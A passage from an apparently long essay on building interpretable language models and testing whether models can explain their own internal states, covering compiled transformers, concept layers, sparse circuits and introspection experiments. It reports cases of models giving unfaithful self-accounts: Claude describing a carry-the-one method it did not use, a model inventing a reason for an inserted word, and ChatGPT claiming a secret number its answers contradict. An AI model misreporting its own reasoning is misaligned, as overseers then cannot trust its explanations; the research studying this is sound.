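The most direct way to build an explanation into a network is to skip training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An operation that treats each position separately becomes a feed-forward block, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler stores each variable in separate dimensions of the residual stream.

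One example program reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "xacx", a feed-forward block computes the variable is_x, whose values are 1, 0, 0 and 1. An attention head then averages is_x over the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14 residual dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. A reader can therefore identify the number that produced an output and say what it means.

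The earlier lending rule, which rejects an application if D (the district is poor) or L (the income is under 20,000) is true, would compile in the same way. One block computes D at the postcode's position and L at the income's. Attention copies both to the position of the verdict, and another block outputs "reject" if either is true. The same network can also answer "why?" by using attention to copy D and L to the position of the reply, then outputting "postcode" if only D is true, "income" if only L is true, and "both" if both are.

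Suppose an applicant from the poor district earns 15,000, and an experimenter sets D to false inside the network but leaves the text, including the postcode, unchanged. The network's explanation changes from "both" to "income". The explanation is grounded, because it depends on the same internal variable as the verdict. One such network refutes the claim that no transformer can base an explanation on its own internal states.

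This network could only process loans. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, and they treat tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods. Tracr also leaves out the rescaling step that real language models use. More recently, *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes writing exact circuits into the weights of pretrained language models without further training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) mentions a processor and a file system that researchers have compiled into Qwen models. A bank could perhaps put its lending rule into a chatbot this way. The bank would know exactly how the rule worked, but it would learn nothing new about the trained weights around it.

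There may also be less need for human programmers. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), current language models wrote the weights of small game-playing networks directly, working from a description of the game and its source code. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Still, every language model got a higher score by writing an ordinary program.

Even light training can break the match between a program and the network compiled from it. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, using a loss that penalized differences from the original's activations at every layer. The smaller network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The program's labels no longer fitted the smaller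 network, which seemed to store the position a token would move to as a single number, while the original had a separate slot for each possible position.

Researchers can also use compiled networks to test outside analysis, since the right answer is known. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two compiled programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines "the previous token is a" with "the current token is b". The two programs agree at all 98 positions in 30 short strings, so their outputs can't be used to tell them apart. Interventions on internal directions distinguished the compiler's own variables from 500 random alternatives. But at the components that produce the final output, all 500 alternatives did equally well, so the usefulness of an intervention can depend on where it is made.

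### A known state and a signal in the wording

A compiled network learns nothing from data. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) instead trained small networks, but forced them to compute through two known variables. Belay wanted to record the causal provenance of each answer and to make the generated text itself contain evidence of the internal state behind it.

The task takes four numbers from 0 to 15, called a, b, c and d. The network has to compute

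$$z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8,$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16, and y is the answer. In the transformer version, which has 546,088 parameters, one part reads a, b and c and outputs one of 16 values for $z_2$. A second part receives only $z_2$ and d, and outputs $z_3$. The last layer receives only $z_3$. Belay trained the network on the correct values of both variables as well as the answer, and no information can get around them.

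For the prompt (1, 1, 2, 1), $z_2$ is 4, $z_3$ is 21 mod 16 = 5, and the answer is 5. Belay then ran the prompt again but replaced the 4 with 12. Now $z_3$ is 61 mod 16 = 13, and the answer is 13 mod 8, which is 5 again. The answer stays the same for every prompt because adding 8 to $z_2$ always adds 8 to $z_3$, and the final mod 8 removes the difference. Somebody who sees only the prompt and the answer can't tell whether the network used 4 or 12.

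To preserve that information, software attached to the network records $z_2$ and $z_3$ as the network uses them. It adds to each record a code made with a secret key, so that a verifier can detect forgeries. After the verifier accepts the record, the value of $z_2$ slightly changes the wording of a short report. Each sentence has six places where any of eight words would fit, such as "Here", "Now" or "Presently" at the start, and each value of $z_2$ makes a different set of four words more likely. Each run produces eight reports of four sentences, for a total of 192 word choices. A detector compares the chosen words with the patterns for all 16 possible values of $z_2$. Both runs of a prompt use the same random draws, so only the state can make their wording differ.

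The transformer passed on all 128 pairs of runs in a public test and all 128 in a second set that Belay had sealed before training. A simpler feed-forward network did equally well. A pair counted as a pass only if both runs computed what they should, the records passed verification and the detector identified the right state each time. Truong objected that interpretability research had produced no causal record for individual actions. Belay's system produces one for every run, but only because its designer decided in advance what the states would be.

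But the network doesn't explain itself here. A separate generator fills in the template, and Belay's software makes the wording reflect $z_2$. If someone tampered with the recorder, the text would clearly signal the wrong state. Belay acknowledges that the system depends on trusting the recorder, the verifier and the keys, and that a signed record stored beside the text would be simpler and stronger evidence. The signal in the wording is useful when the text is separated from its records, but a reader couldn't understand it. The report's sentence about $z_2$ contains the same number in both runs, so it can't be right about both.

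Belay also trained three transformers of similar size on the answers alone. All three got every answer right. In one of them, Belay looked for $z_2$ with linear probes, simple classifiers used to read a variable from a network's activations. None of the 20 places tested met the standard set in advance. The best probe for $z_2$ was right 23.8% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and the best probe for $z_2$ mod 8 was right 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some of the information, and Belay notes that the rest might be there in a form linear probes can't read.

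The arithmetic may also explain the failure. The answer equals (5(a + b + c) + d) mod 8, so the difference between 4 and 12 never affects it, and training only on answers doesn't require the network to track that difference. This supports the view that designers who want a network to use particular variables have to train it to do so. It doesn't show that the variables the network actually used would be hard to find.

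### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Belay's two variables are a small case of a concept bottleneck, a layer of named quantities that every prediction has to pass through. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020 for classifiers. A bank's model might need a dozen quantities, such as "adequate income", but a general language model needs far more because it writes about so many subjects. The company Guide Labs has tried to provide them. *Steerling-8B* (2026), its release announcement, describes a model with 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 more that it learned on its own in training.

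The names come from a pipeline that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe in their technical report. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a classifier labeled the whole training text with these concepts. Some concepts are topics, such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and others describe tone.

The concept layer comes after the transformer's last layer, just before the model computes its scores for output tokens. It splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts: $\hat{k}$ from the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ from the unnamed ones, and a residual ε, which is whatever remains. Each named concept i has a fixed vector $K_i$, and the layer multiplies it by the concept's activation $k_i$, a number between 0 and 1. Since the last step is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

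$$\mathrm{score}(y) = w_y\cdot\hat{k} \;+\; w_y\cdot\hat{u} \;+\; w_y\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where $w_y$ is the vector that the output layer uses for y, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The contribution of one named concept is $k_i\,(w_y\cdot K_i)$. Suppose the bank used such a model, and the score of 4.0 for "reject" consisted of 2.1 from named concepts, 1.4 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. If "credit risk" had an activation of 0.9 and its vector added 2 at full strength, it contributed 1.8. Switching it off in the concept layer, with everything else there held fixed, would lower the score to exactly 2.2.

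This meets the test of prediction under intervention with no error, which no method for analysing finished models can guarantee. But the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were useless. The error terms in attribution graphs guarantee a perfect match in the same way. The explanation's value therefore depends on how much the concepts contribute compared with the residual.

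Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to output scores, and Madsen and colleagues give 89% after the model had been trained to follow instructions. These figures include the unnamed concepts and are calculated by adding the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. If named concepts contributed +10, unnamed ones −10 and the residual +1, the measure would be 20/21, or 95%, although the entire net score came from the residual. Removing the residual is a better test, and Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the team designed the layer without a residual, the model lost enough capability that they put it back.

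### What the design costs

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, slightly above LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) and well below LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After instruction training, it trails LLaMA3 8B by more, scoring 33.6% to LLaMA3 8B's 55.4% on a different set of six benchmarks. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these comparisons can't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance. They are also small by current standards, so matching them would be little evidence that a model with a concept layer could match the best systems.

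For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer shifted the performance trend slightly, and the shift didn't seem to grow. The layer's share of the parameters also falls as models grow, from about 89% at the smallest size to 4% at 8 billion parameters. This is reasonable evidence that named concepts needn't hurt performance more at larger scales, at least when they sit only at the end of the network.

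Because Steerling-8B is trained to fill in hidden tokens, the loan officer could mask the postcode and rerun the form without giving the model a kind of input absent from its training. The scores that the system displays for input words come from a less direct method, Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity at points on a line between the mask and the real word. Training covers the two ends of that line, but the points between them don't correspond to any word. Bilodeau and colleagues also found, on other networks, that this method's scores were close to useless for predicting the effect of a change. Masking the postcode and checking the verdict would therefore be a better test than relying on the postcode's score.

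### Whether the labels fit

In *Steerling-8B*, each concept's contribution is part of the sum that determines the output. This rules out the literal version of an objection raised in a forum post about the model, which is that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. But a concept can have an effect and still have a misleading name, like the quantity labelled "local default rate" that also carried information about ethnicity.

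Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage. Training naturally produces it because the model predicts text better if its concept activations carry extra information. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels early in training, then phased this out because no correct labels are available when people use the model. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the penalty detects only linear overlap. Even the measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 after instruction training.

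The team tested the names by asking people to rate how well each one fitted the words typical of its concept. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. These ratings show that the concepts make sense to people, but not that the model's variables match them. To test that match, a language model judged whether each concept's name fitted the output tokens the concept promotes most, and the names averaged about 3.8 out of 5. This test covers only the promoted tokens. When the team subtracted a concept about academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to produce unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

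A deeper limitation is that the labels describe what a passage is about. When the bank's model writes "reject", the largest contributions might well come from concepts such as "loan refusals" or "formal tone". These would be causes of the word, since removing them would make it less likely, but the applicant would still not learn why the model refused the loan.

The layers before the concept layer are also an ordinary transformer. If "credit risk" was active, the split shows its effect on the verdict but not why it was active, which could have been the income, the postcode or a guess about ethnicity. Steering experiments suggest that the concept names don't apply far back in the network. The team added concept vectors to earlier layers to see whether the model would write about those concepts. Before they trained the model for this, about a third of the concepts never became active, however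 strong the added vector was. Four short phases of training improved the results. Madsen and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't cover the whole network. An analyst could trace the rest by patching activations, with the usual difficulties of that method.

### Tracing an output to training data

Guide Labs also says that Steerling-8B can trace its output to the training data that "drove" it. Retraining the model without each passage in turn would test this directly, but one training run took 320 processors about 21 days, and the training text contains some 11 billion passages. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a passage without retraining, but Madsen and colleagues considered them unworkable at this scale and noted that the estimates can be brittle. OLMoTrace finds passages that match the output word for word. The model could have seen these passages, but a match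 doesn't show that they affected the output.

Steerling-8B instead uses the retrieval method that, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, shows only similarity. It averages its internal vectors over a stretch of output and searches for training passages with similar vectors. The results may not even reflect similarity within the model, because a different model produced the vectors for the training passages and a small extra network translates between the two. In a test with passages from the index, the search found the original passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but a refused applicant who received three articles about lending would still not know whether any of them had affected the decision.

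### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the network simple enough for people to find out what it has learned, without choosing any concepts in advance. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains, so each neuron has just a few connections and can't easily take part in many computations at once.

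The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

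One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, decides whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early block computes two numbers, one marking that a token is an opening quote and the other showing which type it is. A later attention head uses the first number to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The researchers could draw the entire circuit, although each of three such analyses took about a day's work.

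Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head gives all the earlier tokens nearly equal weight and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A high average means that the list is nested. As Wen and colleagues warned, the attention pattern alone would reveal nothing, but the whole circuit can be understood. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200, so the circuit led to the prediction that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a mistake nobody had looked for is much more convincing than one that only fits the examples it came from.

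Those tasks were chosen because they were simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked how much of a sparse network is interpretable when nobody picks the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a test of single weights. The researchers removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. Then, on text not used to write the rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this restored at least three quarters of the lost performance, and if switching the weight on only where the rule didn't apply restored no more than a quarter. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights reliably passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short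 description.

Sparse models have much greater drawbacks than models with a concept layer. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best systems. Making a model sparser makes it easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations, so that the sparse model can stand in for the ordinary one. These results are preliminary, and an explanation of the sparse model would need to be checked on the ordinary one.

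### How far the designs reach

| Network | Size | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr's counting example | 14 residual dimensions | every variable and every step |
| Belay's transformer | 546,088 parameters | the two variables that lead to the answer |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse models | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | circuits for some simple tasks |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | named contributions to the last step |

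The compiled networks show that a transformer can, in principle, compute with variables that people understand and base its explanation on them. In the larger networks, people can understand a smaller part of the computation. Nobody has yet built a general language model whose computation people can follow from input to output. The evidence from Steerling-8B that interpretability requires little sacrifice covers only the last step of the computation.

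The bank may not need one. It could have a language model read the form and fill in a few named fields, then have a small compiled rule make the decision from those fields alone. The explanation of the rule would be complete. The bank would still have to check that the "adequate income" field depended on the income and not on the postcode, which it could do by changing the postcode and seeing whether the field changed.

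## Whether later words can draw on earlier internal states

The compiled lending network could give the true reason for its verdict because attention copied the deciding variables to the position of the reply. But nobody designs the internal states of an ordinary language model, and its replies might not use them. Sarkar assumes that the run producing an explanation has no access to the run that produced the answer. The architecture of a standard transformer partly settles whether this is true, and experiments on trained models settle a little more.

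### What attention can reach

When the officer types "why?", the software runs the model at one new position after another. Let $h_j^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at position j after layer ℓ. At a new position t, layer ℓ computes

$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\big),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks together. The layer can use the stream at every earlier position, but only as it stood on entering that same layer. Whatever layer ℓ itself added at those positions becomes available one layer higher.

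The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, compares this to a program whose memory comes in numbered blocks. The program must visit each block once, in order, and write its own entry there before reading the earlier entries. Later layers therefore get more heavily processed results but have less of the network left to work on them.

Suppose a 64-layer model computes by layer 40 that the district decides the case. At every position of the reply, layer 41 can read that result, and more than 20 layers remain to turn it into a word. If the model doesn't compute the result until layer 62, only layers 63 and 64 can use it. A longer reply doesn't help, because information can move up through the layers and across to later positions, but it can return to lower layers only through a word the model has written.

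Later positions can't directly access some of the numbers computed earlier. Attention weights and the activations of individual feed-forward neurons stay inside their block, and later positions receive only the effect of these values on the residual stream. The model couldn't report how strongly it had attended to the postcode unless some block had written that amount into the stream.

The restriction exists to make training fast. Because no layer uses results from higher layers at earlier positions, a whole text can pass through layer 1 at once, then through layer 2, and so on. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes a design without this restriction. Even its lowest layer can use the highest-level results from earlier positions, and small, shallow models built this way did much better than comparable transformers. The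 restriction is therefore a feature of the usual design that engineers could change, though training would be slower.

### A hidden bit

A two-layer network is enough to show how a later word can report an earlier state. Its input is three digits, each 0 or 1, followed by an equals sign. It answers "yes" or "no", and when the user then types "bit?", it reports an intermediate bit that it used to reach that answer.

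1. At the equals sign, one attention head in layer 1 averages the first two digits and another copies the third. The feed-forward block writes b = 1 into the stream if the average is one half, and b = 0 otherwise, so b records whether the first two digits differ.
2. At the same position, layer 2 compares b with the third digit. The network prints "yes" if they differ and "no" if they match.
3. At "bit?", a head in layer 2 attends to the equals sign and copies b, which was already in the stream there when layer 2 began. The network prints it.

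The inputs 101 and 110 both get the answer "no", but b is 1 for 101 and 0 for 110, and the network reports b correctly in both cases. To check where the report comes from, a researcher can run 101 and set b to 0 at the equals sign after layer 1, leaving all the text unchanged, including the printed "no". The report changes from 1 to 0, so it depends on the state that produced the answer.

If b had first appeared in the last layer, no attention block could have carried it to later positions, and the network would have had to compute b again from the digits. A network built that way would give the same outputs for all eight inputs, but changing b at the equals sign would not change its report.

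### What leaves no trace

The last layer's result becomes a set of probabilities, and only the token sampled from them goes back into the network. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that keys and values depend only on the tokens and the fixed weights, so the randomness of sampling can affect later computation only through the token it selected. If the bank's model gives "approve" a probability of 0.2 and the software draws it, later positions may encode that the word was unlikely, but they can't recover the random number used to draw it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) models this randomness as a separate noise variable outside the network, and replays a choice by generating the same noise again.

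This limit shows up in guessing games. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in which the assistant had to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. In every game it claimed to have chosen a number, but its scores contradicted one another, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end it either named a number that conflicted with most of its scores or said it had forgotten.

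Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a theorem about such games in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They argue that an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation can't both keep its secret undetermined by that conversation and answer consistently with one fixed secret. Suppose "cat" and "cot" both fit the game so far and the player guesses "a". The correct reply differs between the two words, but the agent's reply has the same probabilities whichever word it supposedly chose.

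The proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the text stayed the same. This is true of an unwritten random choice, but not of a choice the network computes from the text. A host that always picked "cat" would meet both conditions. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore go too far when they conclude that a decision the model never writes down leaves no trace in the hardware. The network with the hidden bit had not printed b when the user asked, but attention could still fetch it. A loan decision is like that bit, because the model computes it from the form.

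In these games, a host with no number in mind can avoid contradictions by making sure that at least one number still fits every score it has given. In simulations, games against such a host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against an honest one. Similarly, a model whose explanations never conflict with its answers may still have no access to how it reached them.

Attention can't retrieve a record of training either, since the network doesn't store one. To answer correctly that it learned from web pages, a model must have learned this as a fact or be able to infer it.

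Software can also delete states that the architecture would have kept. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that many services discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, although some newer ones retain it. Suppose the bank's model decided the case in reasoning that the service then deleted. When the officer asks "why?", the positions that held the reasoning are gone. If the service has also rebuilt the cache from the remaining text, the states at the word "reject" no longer reflect that reasoning either.

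### Whether the cache only saves time

A sceptic could object that the cache only saves computation, since the software could delete it, run the model over the whole transcript again and get the same reply. On this view, a model that explains its answer is only rereading the conversation, which anybody with a copy could do.

The sceptic is right about the software, since processing a text all at once and processing it word by word with a cache are the same computation, as nostalgebraist stresses. But running the transcript again recreates the earlier states, including b, and attention retrieves them just as before, so the reply depends on them whether the software stored or rebuilt them. Another reader of the transcript, or a different model, wouldn't compute those states. If the bank updates its model before the applicant asks for a reason, the reply can draw only on the states the new model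 computes from the old text.

The objection does show why correct answers are weak evidence that a model draws on its earlier states. In ordinary use, the text and the weights fix every earlier state, so a model could report a state correctly by using it or by working from the text alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that this had undermined earlier experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, and these classifiers matched or outperformed the models.

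Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem removes a different worry, that the network may have lost the relevant information by the time it replies. The last vector almost surely identifies the text, and the text and weights together determine every earlier activation. But this doesn't mean that the network can use the information. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, which can't explain anything. The vectors for different texts can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors in the test were 0.001 apart. That is far above the threshold of one millionth that Nikolaou and colleagues set for a collision, but nothing guarantees that later layers can act on so small a difference.

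### Injecting a concept

To test whether a model's report depends on its internal state or only on the text, researchers have to change one without changing the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) did this by concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then added a vector to the residual stream at one layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

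Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. Without an injection, the released Claude models claimed no detections in 100 trials. To check whether the vectors just made "yes" more likely, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models didn't answer "yes" more often. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

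The injection in this experiment continued while the model wrote its reply, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of earlier states. Lindsey's test with prefilled answers comes closer to doing so. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then wrote the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey reran the conversation with the "bread" vector added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer, the model accepted the word as intended more often. The vector for a random word had a smaller effect, and adding the "bread" vector only at the later question didn't produce the effect.

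The conversation up to the model's last reply was the same in both runs, so that reply depended on earlier activations, contrary to Sarkar's premise. What those activations represented is less clear. The model may have compared the printed word with a stored plan, as Lindsey suggests, or it may have judged that "bread" suited a sentence whose internal states now contained a trace of bread. In either case, access to earlier activations didn't lead to a true explanation. When the model accepted the word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although the word was there only because Lindsey had inserted it.

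### Changing only the cache

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They stored the resulting keys and values, then removed the vector so that it would not disturb the network while it answered. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The text is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in that probability must come through the stored keys and values.

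At first, an injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. The team then added a document to the prompt that explained how the cache carries information between positions and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Averaged over several prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random vectors of the same size, so noise explains little of the effect. The probability barely changed for questions with obvious answers, but it changed by up to 25.8 points for questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be greater uncertainty.

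The document had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it, largely because the model claimed an injection on 97% of the trials that had none. These figures imply that it claimed one on only about 73% of the trials that did have one. The cache still affected the answer, but an injection made the model less likely to report one.

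Even in Qwen, the description of the procedure didn't have to be correct. Falsely telling the model that somebody had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The best result, 84% accuracy, came from a page of meaningless Latin followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. These results show that altered internal states can affect the answer, but not that the model can reliably describe what happened to it.

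The model's replies also understated what was in its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the network's output step to intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. So even when the model answers "no", the information may have reached the position of the reply without determining the word.

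In a forum post about their experiment, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that transformers have a persistent state within a conversation, and add that recomputing the cache makes no difference to the model. Recomputing it makes no difference in ordinary conversations, but in the experiment, rebuilding the cache from the text would erase the injected concept. This is why the experiment can separate the state from the text.

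*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced the route such information takes. The researchers gave three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a prompt with ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of the tokens, or at none, and asked the model which one had changed. The models named the right position on 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates overstate how well the models do on concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

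In each model, one or two attention heads helped select the position to report. At the end of the prompt, these heads attended to the token just after the altered one, and that later token could draw on the altered state. When the researchers redirected the heads to a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer, though less consistently in one of the models. A separate group of 32 heads in earlier layers influenced whether the model reported any change.

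### An alarm without content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, think that models notice something unusual without having access to what it is. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, up to 54% of Qwen3-235B's usable replies reported detecting something, but at most 14% named the right concept. Of the model's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, but they weren't.

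Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. The model claimed detections about as often as before, but at most of the layers tested it mentioned the injected concept far less. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. These results fit an account in which an internal alarm produces the claim of detection, and continued injection then pushes the model towards the right word. But the alarm isn't very specific. When they injected at one of the layers where detection was most convincing, the model also claimed, in 29% of usable replies, to feel as though it had hands.

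Singh and colleagues tested whether models report injections specifically. On some trials they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections. They still couldn't distinguish the prompts from injections when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third option. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues answer that a prompt changes hidden states too, so a model that confuses prompts with injections may have access to the change but be wrong about its source. In small models, a report of an injection may not reflect detection at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes yes-or-no tests of these models as confounded by a general shift towards "yes".

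The mechanism found so far is compatible with an alarm. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced a path in which the injected vector activates features in the next few layers, which suppress later "gate" features that otherwise favour the answer "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that, in the same work, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Some of the denials therefore seem to come from how companies train models to respond.

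In the cache experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave their model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Using the logit lens at layer 62, they could recover up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. A signal that only marks something as unusual couldn't provide this information. But performance was uneven. With the explanatory document, the reading was "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that was correct, but also on 43% of trials overall. Lederman and Mahowald object that the recovered information shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the process behind the claim of detection can use them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this objection.

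Changing an earlier internal state changed the model's later words, which refutes the premise that later words have no access to earlier states. This holds even if the model can report only that something unusual happened, and not what it was. But a report like "Something unusual happened while I read the form" doesn't tell the loan applicant why the loan was refused.

### From access to explanation

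The bank's model can explain a refusal from its own states only if the postcode's effect is in the residual stream at some position, in a layer early enough for attention to retrieve it later. The architecture permits this. But the model must also have learned to retrieve the effect when asked why it refused, and to report it instead of repeating what lenders usually say. The injection experiments give little reason to expect that it has. Lindsey and colleagues added large, artificial vectors, usually told the model to look for them, and chose the layers and strengths that worked best. The postcode's effect is a normal part of processing a form, so a mechanism that detects unusual states may not respond to it.

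Training may not teach models to retrieve the true cause of a verdict either. Lindsey suggests that models learned to check their answers against earlier internal states because this helps them recognise words that a user has inserted into their responses. Retrieving the true cause has no such obvious benefit when a plausible reason predicts the next words of a conversation just as well.

A direct test would use two applications that the model rejected, one because of the postcode and the other because of the income. A researcher would keep the text of the first, replace the internal states behind its verdict with those from the second, and ask "why?" If the model answered "because of the income", even though the text came from the postcode case, its explanation would depend on the states that had produced the verdict. None of these experiments did this with an ordinary answer.

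## Whether a model's account of itself shares causes with its behaviour

Researchers can ask a model how it produced an ordinary answer, then compare its explanation with an outside analysis that has traced the process. Anthropic did this with a simple sum, and the model's explanation was wrong.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it computes this using parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

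That is the method schools teach, and it passes a version of the loan officer's test because it correctly implies that changing 36 to 37 would change the answer to 96. But the steps in between are wrong, since the paths the researchers traced include no carried 1, and the reply leaves out the rough estimate. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

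Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such text to guide it. Nothing in that training forces the model's explanation to match its calculation. Sarkar makes nearly the same claim about all self-explanations, and the evidence for this sum supports it. The researchers' attribution graphs miss much of the computation, so the network might carry a 1 somewhere they didn't see. Even then, the model's explanation would omit paths that contributed to the answer.

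Addition is a hard test, though, because a famous explanation is available to repeat. A fairer one would use behaviour that no text explains.

### Preferences learned from choices alone

Atkinson and colleagues created such behaviour by adapting an earlier experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random tastes in some class of objects. "Gregor Samsa", for example, chooses between washing machines on five attributes, including noise and price. The value of a machine x to him is

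$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

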